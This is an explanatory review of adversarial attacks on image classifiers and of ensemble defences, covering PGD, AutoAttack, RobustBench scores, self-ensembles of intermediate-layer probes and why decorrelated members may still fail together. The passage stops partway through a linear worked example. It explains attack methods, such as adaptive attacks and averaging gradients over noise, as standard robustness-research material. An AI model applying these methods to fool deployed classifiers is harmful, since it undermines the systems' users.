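# Ensembles of intermediate-layer predictions as a defence against adversarial attack, compared with ensembles of independent models and checkpoints

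## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and ensembles

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Typically, the input is a photograph, and a change too faint for a person to notice moves a network's prediction from "dog" to "car". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites two 2013 papers for the idea, one by Szegedy and colleagues and one by Biggio and colleagues, and reports that other researchers quickly found flaws in the tests of most defences proposed since. Some defences use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several predictors, called *members*, in the hope that a change that fools one member will not fool the others. The members may be separately trained networks, copies of one network saved at different points in its training (*checkpoints*), or predictions from successive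 layers of a single network. The last kind of ensemble, a *self-ensemble*, needs only one network. Since 2024, researchers have disputed how well it resists attack.

### The classifier and the attacker

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the *logits*, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Take a network with three classes and a photograph of a cat, for which the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

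$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here that gives about 71% for cat, 26% for dog and the small remainder for truck. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a *loss*, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For this photograph the loss is 0.35. Suppose an attacker alters some pixels and the logits become 1.2 for cat and 1.6 for dog, while truck's is unchanged. The loss rises to 0.96 and the prediction becomes "dog". An attacker can change the prediction without making the cat's logit very low, as long as one other logit exceeds it.

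A *threat model* is a description of the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge, and it determines which attacks count as fair. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, whereas a *targeted* attack must produce a particular wrong class chosen by the attacker, which is harder.

An L∞ bound usually limits the attacker: $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image. Each colour value can therefore change by at most $\epsilon$. Most of the tests that matter for ensemble defences use $\epsilon = 8/255$, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale on which computers store colour. They use two datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes both. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.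 CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but a hundred classes, so each class has only 500 training images.

Eight steps is only about 3% of the range, but the attacker can change all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels in red, green and blue) at once. If a logit were a weighted sum of those values on a scale of 0 to 1, the attacker could move each value in the more harmful direction and shift the total by $3072 \times 8/255$, or about 96, times the average size of a weight. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave roughly like them for small changes to the input.

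The standard assumption is that the attacker has *white-box* access, meaning that they know the whole model, including its weights and its defence. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. They allow a defence to draw fresh random numbers at each prediction, provided the attacker knows the distribution. They concede that the L∞ bound matches real threats badly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect it, but they argue for keeping it because a model that fails under such a narrow bound will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

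### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a network whose weights $\theta$ the attacker can read but not alter, find the permitted change that raises the loss $L$ the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

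Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attackers climb towards a solution. The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small move would raise the loss. Every value then takes a small step in its harmful direction. Any value that has strayed more than 8 steps from the original goes back to the limit, and the round begins again:

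$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, the sign function keeps the direction of each step and discards its magnitude, and $\Pi$ is the return to the permitted region. (The name is slightly off, since the attacker is going uphill on the loss.)

PGD can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD, so it does not cover defences that make the gradients uninformative. Several later defences had this effect, often without their designers noticing.

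The same formula yields a defence. *Adversarial training* puts the attacker's maximisation inside the usual minimisation over weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, adversarial training means attacking each batch of training images and then training on the attacked images with their correct labels. This is slow because every training step includes an attack. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, called *clean accuracy*. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. In about half of the pairings across all its benchmarks, the architectures are only similar. With exact matches only, the losses are 7.9 and 14.0 points,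 so the CIFAR-100 figure is less reliable than the CIFAR-10 one. The loss is considerable by either estimate, and a defence that needed no adversarial training would be useful.

### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper limit

*Robust accuracy* is, strictly, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard under bounds of this kind even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but the attack may miss adversarial examples for other images.

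Other methods, known as certification, prove a lower limit on robust accuracy. This is usually far below the upper limit found by attacks, but the two are close for one entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, a small CIFAR-10 network. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true value lies between these figures. Few people would want to use this network, however, because its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For nearly all other models, and for every ensemble defence discussed below, only the upper limit is known.

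So everything hangs on the quality of the attack, and for years each team chose and tuned its own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The second fault is easy to see in the cat example. Multiply all three logits by 100, and the prediction for every image stays the same. But the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, the loss and its gradient both come out as zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The network is exactly as vulnerable as before and looks invulnerable. Their replacement loss divides the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit:

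$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $\pi$ orders the logits from highest to lowest. In the example this is $-1/3$ both before and after the multiplication.

Croce and Hein's suite, *AutoAttack*, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss. The second uses the same version of PGD with a targeted form of their new loss, tried against nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries changes and checks the model's output, up to 5,000 times per image. The suite needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, by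 more than ten points for 13 models. They offered it as a minimal test for new defences and said explicitly that it was not definitive.

The stronger test is an *adaptive attack*, which is designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues argue that tests without one are of very limited use because every off-the-shelf attack was developed against older defences.

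RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on each model and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found by AutoAttack or any other attack. On its CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy had 0.0% robust accuracy, and four published defences had 1.35% or less. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for which they had reported 46%, had 44.04%. The top entry reached 73.71% after adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images and the 50,000 real ones. The runner-up, MeanSparse, would have ranked first with its 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack had reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The top entry on the CIFAR-100 list had 42.66%.

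Croce and colleagues excluded from the leaderboard classifiers that have zero gradients, run an optimisation loop for each prediction, or use randomness. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and no standard test handles them reliably. The rule on randomness affects self-ensembles because the best-known defence of that type adds random noise to its input. Its reported scores come from AutoAttack, but the leaderboard has not independently tested it.

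### What ensembles do for ordinary images

Ensembles have an older use in which they work well, namely raising accuracy when nobody is attacking. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. Train $M$ networks of the same design on the same data, each from its own random starting weights and with the data in its own random order, and average their probabilities:

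$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x)$$

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, five together 19.1%, and ten together 18.7%.

The gain comes from mistakes that the members do not share, because the average is usually right when one network errs and four are right. If three networks each erred on 10% of images, independently of one another, a majority vote would err on only 2.8%. Real networks are far from independent. A majority vote of five independent networks, each with an error rate of 22.2%, would be wrong less than 8% of the time, but the actual ensemble was wrong 19.1% of the time. The comparison is rough because the ensemble averages probabilities instead of voting, but most of the mistakes are evidently common to all five networks. An ensemble works best when its members are accurate and fail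 on different inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite an older result of Breiman's on forests of decision trees, which bounds a forest's error by the strength of its trees and the correlation between them.

If the members fail on different inputs, a change that fools all of them may well be rare, but rarity protects only against chance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure. An attacker does not draw inputs at random. The average of five networks is itself one function of the pixels, so an attacker with white-box access can run PGD on it, following its gradient towards an input on which the members are wrong together. Robust accuracy depends on whether any point within the bound makes the members' mistakes coincide, and accuracy on ordinary images,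 which measures how often they coincide by accident, puts hardly any limit on it.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) tested ensembles of ten ordinarily trained networks, combined by the mean or the median. These ensembles resisted weak attacks somewhat better than a single network did, but their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255. The paper proposed an ensemble with different members and a different combining rule.

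Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined self-ensembles, that rule and noisy copies of each image at several resolutions, and reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. For *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained a single self-ensemble with the released code. Attacks adapted to it cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images. They did not attack the larger model that reached 72%, which combined three self-ensembles and was not public.

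## Four ways to form an ensemble

The ten averaged networks with about 0% robust accuracy differ from the model with 72% in their members, the rule that combines them and the form in which they receive the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built four kinds of ensemble. Each uses a combining rule, such as the mean or their own CrossMax, to turn its members' logits into a single prediction. The four kinds differ in how much their members have in common, which also determines most of the compute they need.

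### Independent models and checkpoints

Write $F(x;\theta)$ for the logits that a network with weights $\theta$ gives an image $x$. An ensemble of *independent models* has the members

$$F(x;\theta_1),\; F(x;\theta_2),\; \dots,\; F(x;\theta_M)$$

where each $\theta_m$ comes from its own training run with its own random start, as in the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Every cost grows with $M$. There are $M$ training runs, $M$ sets of weights to store, and $M$ forward passes for each prediction (a forward pass is one computation from the pixels to the logits). Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, thought this impractical. One copy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, takes 240 MB, so a hundred take 24 GB. They added that many different models of similar accuracy are hard to find.

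A *checkpoint ensemble* takes all its members from one training run. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's version uses the networks from the last three epochs, $F(x;\theta^{(T-2)})$, $F(x;\theta^{(T-1)})$ and $F(x;\theta^{(T)})$, where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the weights after epoch $t$ (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and $T is the number of epochs in the run. This takes one training run instead of the three needed for independent models, but prediction still requires a pass through each of three stored networks.

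These three checkpoints are probably very similar. The paper describes the training schedule inconsistently, once as 20 epochs at a single learning rate and once as ten epochs followed by three at a tenth of that rate. If the second description is right, all three checkpoints come from the slow phase, when the weights move roughly a tenth as far per epoch as before. Fort and Lakshminarayanan were somewhat surprised that combining such similar checkpoints helped. *Snapshot ensembles*, an older variant, repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during training to make the checkpoints differ more.

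### One network read at every layer

A self-ensemble needs one set of weights. Let $f_i(x)$ be the activations of layer $i$, that is, the numbers that the layer passes on when the network processes $x$. A *head* $h_i$ turns them into logits, so the members are

$$h_1(f_1(x)),\; h_2(f_2(x)),\; \dots,\; h_L(f_L(x))$$

Here each head is a *linear probe*, a single linear layer:

$$h_i(f_i(x)) = W_i f_i(x) + b_i$$

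One forward pass computes all the $f_i(x)$, so each extra member requires only one more matrix multiplication. The members are also nested, since layer 20, for example, receives the image only through layer 19. In a ResNet, the type of network used in most of these experiments, each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Neighbouring probes therefore have closely related inputs.

For their main results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a ResNet152 pretrained to classify ImageNet. They replaced its first and last layers with randomly initialised ones, to fit a new kind of input and the CIFAR classes, and trained the whole network on CIFAR at a low learning rate. Then they froze its weights and trained one linear probe per layer for one epoch each, so each probe could use only the information already in its layer. They also trained a smaller ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from random weights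 for 500 epochs, and trained its probes for two epochs each. This version shows that the method does not depend on ImageNet pretraining.

Their evidence that layers fail separately comes from attacks on single layers of a network in which they fitted only the probes to CIFAR-10 and left the ImageNet weights unchanged. The headline scores come from a different network, which was trained differently.

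The number of members in an intermediate-layer ensemble depends on what counts as a layer. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives the number as 54 for ResNet152. The 152 in the name is the number of layers with weights. Most of these are grouped into 50 blocks of three, so the 54 members evidently correspond to the blocks and a few other stages.

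Training the heads jointly with the network would give a different model, because each head's loss would also change the weights of the layers below it. The early layers would learn to make the class easy to predict from their outputs, which might make the later layers work less well. If the network is frozen, training the heads doesn't change its layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's account covers the models whose scores they reported. It is less certain that it also holds for the model Zhang and colleagues attacked, because that model came from the public code. Fort calls this code a quick demonstration notebook with a much weaker model than the paper's. The description of a separate reproduction, Hugging Face's *self ensembling resnet152*, lists 16 epochs of training at one learning rate but not whether the network was frozen.

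Although this ensemble uses one network, its probes also need memory. Wolfram's *ResNet-152 Trained on ImageNet Competition Data* lists the original network at about 60 million weights, or 244 MB. Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that each probe takes all the activations of its layer as input, flattened into one list. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an early block of ResNet152 outputs a 56 by 56 grid with 256 numbers at each point, so the list has 802,816 entries and a ten-class probe needs about 8 million weights.

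The probes on the 50 blocks have about 131 million weights in total for CIFAR-10, more than twice as many as the network itself, and 1.3 billion for CIFAR-100. At four bytes per weight, the CIFAR-100 probes would take up about 5.3 GB, as much as 21 copies of ResNet152. If the code first averages each grid to a single point, as many classifiers do, the CIFAR-10 total falls to about half a million weights and the extra memory is negligible. In either case, the ensemble saves training runs and forward passes.

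### Ensembles of self-ensembles

The fourth kind applies the idea twice. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained three ResNet152s in separate runs, made each into a self-ensemble, and combined the three results. With $R$ for the combining rule, the output is

$$R\big(S_1(x),\, S_2(x),\, S_3(x)\big), \qquad S_r(x) = R\big(h^r_1(f^r_1(x)),\, \dots,\, h^r_L(f^r_L(x))\big)$$

where $r$ numbers the runs. This is the model that reached 72%. It costs three training runs and three forward passes, like any ensemble of three networks, plus three sets of probes.

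| Kind | What the members share | Training | Forward passes per prediction | Storage for ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ independent models | Design and training data | $M$ runs | $M$ | $M$ × 244 MB |
| Self-ensemble | Data, starting point, and all weights up to the earlier of any two layers | One run, then the probes | 1 | 244 MB plus probes |
| Three checkpoints | Data, starting point, and the run up to the earliest checkpoint | One run | 3 | About 0.7 GB |
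| Three self-ensembles | Between runs: data and the pretrained start. Within a run: as for one self-ensemble | Three runs, then three sets of probes | 3 | About 0.7 GB plus three sets of probes |

### The multi-resolution input

All the ResNet152s in the headline results receive the image in an unusual form. The procedure makes copies of the 32 by 32 image at 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges them back to 32 by 32, and stacks them with the full-resolution image. Each version has three colour channels, so the stack has 12:

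$$\bar{X} = \big[\,\mathrm{rescale}_{32}(\mathrm{rescale}_r(X))\,\big]_{r \,\in\, \{32,\,16,\,8,\,4\}}$$

Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels in each direction, a small change in contrast and a small shift between colour and grey. Finally, the procedure enlarges all 12 channels to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size for these ResNets. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give the strength of the noise as 0.1 in one passage and 0.2 in another, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The attacker's limit of 8/255 is about 0.03 on that scale, so the noise is typically three or six times as large as the biggest change the attacker may make to any value.

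Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea of stacking copies of an image at different resolutions from the human eye. The eye makes tiny involuntary movements and sees sharply only at the centre of its field, so the brain judges an object from many slightly different views. The coarser copies should also give some protection because they are harder to change. One pixel of the 4 by 4 copy stands for 64 pixels of the original. If shrinking averages them, a perturbation that moves each of the 64 up or down by 8 steps at random moves their average by only about one step. To change the coarse copy by the full 8 steps, the attacker has to push a whole block of pixels the same way. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore say the stack reduces the number of dimensions open to the attacker.

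But the form of the input is evidently not enough by itself to make the network robust. The stack still contains the full-resolution image, and resizing is ordinary arithmetic, so an attacker with white-box access can compute gradients through it. Robustness also depended on training. With a high learning rate, the network could reach good clean accuracy and still have low robust accuracy, and even at a low rate, robust accuracy peaked early and then declined. These robustness results come from tests on 128 images with two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

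It is clearer to treat the stacking as a change to the input, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan call it "a very direct form of ensembling". The network's first layer takes weighted sums across all 12 channels, so the four versions merge immediately and the network produces one set of logits, with no separate predictions to combine. The self-ensembles and checkpoint ensembles in the headline results all use this stacked input, whereas they describe no change to the ten ResNet18s except a new final layer. The gap between 0% and 72% therefore cannot be attributed to the choice of members alone.

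### Methods with similar names

*Random Self-Ensemble*, proposed by Liu and colleagues, inserts a *noise layer*, which adds fresh random numbers to its input, before every convolution layer of a network. The network processes each image several times with different noise, and the method adds up the resulting probabilities. The members share all their weights and differ only in the noise; the method doesn't use predictions from intermediate layers. Only one network has to be stored, but each member requires a full forward pass. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at about ten members.

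The noise has to be present during training as well. Adding it to an already trained network reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to about 20%. Training with noise works because the average loss of the noisy networks is an upper bound on the loss of their averaged prediction, and training lowers that bound. For example, if two draws of noise assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average loss is 0.65, whereas the averaged probability, 0.6, has a loss of 0.51.

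Liu and colleagues also argued that the noise smooths the network. For small noise $\eta$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(\eta)\big] \approx \ell(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2_\eta\, \ell(0)$$

so training penalises sharp curvature in the loss. They went on to equate this penalty with a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input, but that step assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not generally have.

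In their main experiment, an attack that cut an unprotected network's accuracy from 92% to under 10% left their network at 86.1%. The attack limits the total squared change to the image instead of the largest change to any one value, so this figure is not comparable with the L∞ results above. They say the noise was partly meant to mislead attacks that follow gradients. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many draws and recover much of its direction, so a high score against an attack that does not do this is weak evidence of robustness.

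*Weight averaging* uses checkpoints, but the result is a single network:

$$F\left(x;\ \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\theta^{(T-2)}+\theta^{(T-1)}+\theta^{(T)}\big)\right)$$

Averaging the weights of three checkpoints generally gives a different result from averaging their outputs. Take a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. One copy has weights 2 and 0.5, another has 0.5 and 2, and both return the input unchanged, so the average of their outputs does too. The averaged weights are 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply the input by about 1.56. For checkpoints with very similar weights, weight averaging has roughly the same effect as averaging the outputs and needs a third of the computation at prediction time. It cannot replace a median or CrossMax, though, because it leaves no separate predictions to combine. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used both techniques in different places. They averaged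 the weights of their ResNet18, trained from scratch, over its last three epochs and then attached probes to the resulting network, so it is a self-ensemble and not a checkpoint ensemble.

*Multi-exit networks* most resemble self-ensembles because they also have classifier heads on intermediate layers, but their purpose is to save computation. The network stops at the first head that is confident enough, so an easy image may need only a few layers. Usually one head decides, and an attacker has to fool only that head. A self-ensemble always runs every layer and combines the heads' predictions, so it saves no computation compared with the plain network.

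### Are three fine-tunings of one network independent?

An ensemble can be made by training one downloaded ImageNet network further on CIFAR-10 in three separate runs. The three resulting networks are not independent by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' definition, because they do not each have their own random starting weights. Only the replaced layers start at random. In a ResNet152 with 12 input channels and ten classes, these layers hold about 58,000 of the 58 million weights, or 0.1%.

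The three self-ensembles behind the 72% figure started this way, as did the ten ResNet18s that Fort and Lakshminarayanan present as separate models. The new final layer holds less than 0.05% of each ResNet18's weights. By contrast, the ten small convolutional networks in *Multi-attacks* (2023) meet the strict definition, since each was trained on CIFAR-10 from a separate initialisation.

A common start matters because fine-tuning tends to leave the networks close together. The *ens_for_transfer* project, listed on Ecosyste.ms, studied transfer learning with ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint and called the region around that checkpoint the "pre-train basin". The ensembles improved when their members explored the basin more widely, but got worse when members left it and lost the benefit of pretraining. This limits how different fine-tuned members can usefully become, at least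 in transfer learning.

Averaging the weights of two networks is a rough test of how close they are. Two fine-tunings from the same loss basin can often be averaged into a working classifier, known as a *model soup*. Averaging usually fails for networks trained from separate random starts, because the same feature may sit in different units of each. By this test, three fine-tunings are closer to checkpoints than the word "independent" implies, although they share only their pretraining, while checkpoints share almost the entire run.

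The ten ResNet18s are more accurately called "separately fine-tuned" than "independent", because they share features learned from ImageNet. An attack on one of those features may well work on all ten, so the ensemble's near-zero robust accuracy under both mean and median aggregation is weak evidence about networks trained from separate random starts.

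## Why decorrelated predictions should resist attack

All four kinds of ensemble defence rest on the same argument:

1. The members err on different changes to the input.
2. To fool the ensemble, a single change has to fool enough members at once.
3. Such a change is rarer than one that fools a single member, or has to be larger.
4. The ensemble is therefore more robust than its members.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan observe that when a change is built to fool one layer's probe, the probes on distant layers mostly still predict correctly. They call this *adversarial layer de-correlation*, and infer that an attacker has to find a change that works consistently across all layers.

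The observation that members err on different changes supports, by itself, only the claim that changes which fool enough members are rarer, not that they are larger. The argument for robustness depends on their being larger, because rarity does not stop an attacker who follows gradients, whereas the threat model limits the size of a change. If every change that fools enough members exceeds 8/255, the image is safe.

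The number of members an attacker must fool depends on how the ensemble combines their predictions. In a majority vote of five, the attacker must fool three. If the ensemble averages logits, fooling one can be enough, because the attacker can push one network's logit for the wrong class so high that it dominates the average, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out.

*Error-correcting output codes* let us calculate the minimum number of members an attacker must fool. Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested them as a defence in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. Each member predicts whether the image belongs to a certain group of classes. Each class has a string of correct outputs, and the ensemble predicts the class whose string is closest to the members' outputs. If every two strings differ in at least $\theta$ places, the prediction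 stays correct with up to $\lfloor(\theta-1)/2\rfloor$ wrong outputs. The attacker therefore has to fool at least four members out of 16 when $\theta = 8$, and at least eight out of 32 when $\theta = 16$.

Doubling the code's length from 16 to 32 members did not make it more robust, which suggests that each additional member is not a separate obstacle. Under the strongest L∞ attack on each, at a bound of about 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.4% with 16 members and 25.0% with 32. (Philippon and Gagné used a smooth version of the decoding, so the counts of four and eight are approximate.) Both accuracies are well above the roughly 0% of an ordinary ensemble of 16 independent networks, so giving members different tasks evidently helped. Most of this gain disappeared when groups of four members shared nine of their eleven convolution layers, which left the 16-member code with 1.4% robust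 accuracy. Sharing also leaves fewer weights in total, which may account for part of the drop, but the result is a bad sign for self-ensembles, whose members share nearly everything.

### Independent errors and an attacker who searches

The intuition behind the argument comes from random errors. Suppose that five members each err on 30% of inputs, independently of one another. The probability that at least three of them are wrong is

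$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k} = 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 \approx 16.3\%$$

With 25 such members it would be under 2%.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) applies this reasoning to attacks. (A Rashomon set is a collection of models that fit the data about equally well.) One of its theorems assumes that the members' failures are independent, and another allows weak correlations between them. Both assume that the attack fools each member less than half the time, and both treat the attack as a fixed rule that assigns a perturbation to each data point. But an attacker who can read the members' weights can choose a rule that makes the failures coincide, so failures that are independent under one attack may not be under another.

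Even an attacker who never targets the ensemble as a whole can succeed on far more than 16.3% of images. Suppose that an attack on one of the five members always fools that member and fools each of the other four 30% of the time, independently. The attacker needs to fool at least two of those four for a majority, which happens on 34.8% of images. The attacker can also try attacking each of the five members in turn. If these attempts are independent, at least one succeeds on about 88% of images. An image counts against robust accuracy if any attempt succeeds, so low transfer between members gives much less protection than it seems to.

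A valid version of the majority argument needs a much stronger assumption. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this version alongside the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent, mostly correct voters is more reliable than one voter. It assumes that each member has probability $\rho > 0.5$ of classifying *every* input within the bound correctly, and that these events are independent across members. The majority is then robust at least as often as the binomial formula gives, which is 83.7% for five members with $\rho = 0.7$.

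An attacker cannot evade this guarantee, because it covers every permitted change. But it requires members that are individually robust on most images, and ordinary networks at 8/255 have $\rho$ close to zero. The guarantee is therefore useful for ensembles of robust models, whereas ensemble defences are attractive because they might combine brittle members into a robust ensemble. That would require the members to fail at different points within the bound.

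### Overlapping failure sets

For a given image $x$, let the *failure set* of member $i$ be all the permitted changes that fool it:

$$A_i(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and member } i \text{ misclassifies } x+\delta\}$$

An attacker can make a majority of five members wrong exactly when some $\delta$ lies in at least three of the sets. (With more than two classes, the wrong members may also have to agree on a class, depending on how the vote treats ties and split votes.)

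A transfer test checks whether one point in $A_1$, the one the attack algorithm found, also lies in $A_2$. If it does not, other points in $A_1$ still might. An attack that searches for a point in both sets can succeed far more often than one that transfers from a single model. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used 100 ImageNet photographs to build targeted attacks against five networks, one at a time. The other networks predicted the attacker's chosen class on at most 4% of the images. When the researchers instead attacked the average of four networks, each of the four predicted the chosen class on 63% to 99% of the images.

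The joint attacks changed the images by a root-mean-square of about 30 steps out of 255, compared with 23 for the single-network attacks. Both are far beyond an 8-step limit, so the experiment does not show that the overlap is non-empty at 8/255. But larger changes did not make the single-network attacks transfer better, so the extra distortion does not explain the difference. Untargeted joint attacks changed the images less than untargeted single-network attacks did. They fooled all four networks on every image with a change of about 17 steps, although the attack settings differed from those for single networks.

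Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a direct measure of the overlap. It is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together fool a given share of a pool of $M$ models, divided by $M$. An ensemble that fails when 60% of its members fail is vulnerable if a single input can fool 60% of them. Their algorithm attacks all the models jointly, then repeatedly attacks those not yet fooled. It can overestimate the number of inputs needed, since a better attack might need fewer.

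Researchers compared pools of small classifiers trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At a perturbation size of 0.05, a pool that mixed architectures, data splits and training procedures took substantially more distinct attacks to fool than one whose members differed only in their random starting weights, which is how ensembles of independent models are usually built. In another test, training 20 students on labels from one teacher network substantially reduced the number of attacks needed to fool 85% of them, without noticeably changing how easily an attack on a single student succeeded. Scores for single models therefore do not measure how much their failure sets overlap.

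Failure sets overlap partly because they are wide. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which an image can be changed to fool a network. If a change needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the steepest possible rise in the loss to succeed, up to $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can achieve it, so a fifth of the steepest rise would allow 25. On MNIST, they found an average of 44 such directions per image for one fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper one. This overlap is very unlikely to be chance, since two randomly oriented 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional pixel space almost surely meet only at the origin. For two convolutional networks the numbers were 15 and 2, so the overlap varies greatly with the architecture.

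An attacker has even more directions to choose from with large photographs. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports over 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for 30% of the images tested on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, under an L∞ bound.

The other reason is that the decision boundaries of different networks lie in nearly the same places. For Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST networks, the average distance from an image to the boundary along an adversarial direction was 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first along the same line. So on average, a change about 20% larger than the minimum for one network should be enough to fool both. This overlap is not inevitable, though. The same paper describes a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although neither model is robust.

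### A linear example

How much could a fully decorrelated ensemble gain? The following calculation is the author's own. Take four members that all give the correct class the same lead $m$ over the same rival class. Suppose that the lead changes linearly with the input, so that member $i$'s lead after a change $\delta$ is $m + w_i \cdot \delta$, and let the absolute values of the entries of each gradient $w_i$ add up to 1 ($\|w_i\|_1 = 1$). The worst change with an L∞ size of $\epsilon$ moves every value in its harmful direction and lowers the lead by $\epsilon\|w_i\|_1 = \epsilon$. One member therefore flips at $\epsilon = m$. The average of the four flips at

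$$\epsilon = \frac{m}{\|\bar w\|_1}, \qquad \bar w = \tfrac{1}{4}(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4)$$

Suppose first that each member uses a separate set of pixels. Averaging divides each weight by four, but four times as many pixels have weights, so $\|\bar w\|_1 = 1$ and the ensemble flips at $m$, like a single member. The L∞ bound applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every member's pixels by the full amount at once. All four members then flip together, and no rule for combining their predictions can help. Yet an attack on one member's pixels doesn't affect the other three, so transfer is zero and the gradients are exactly perpendicular.

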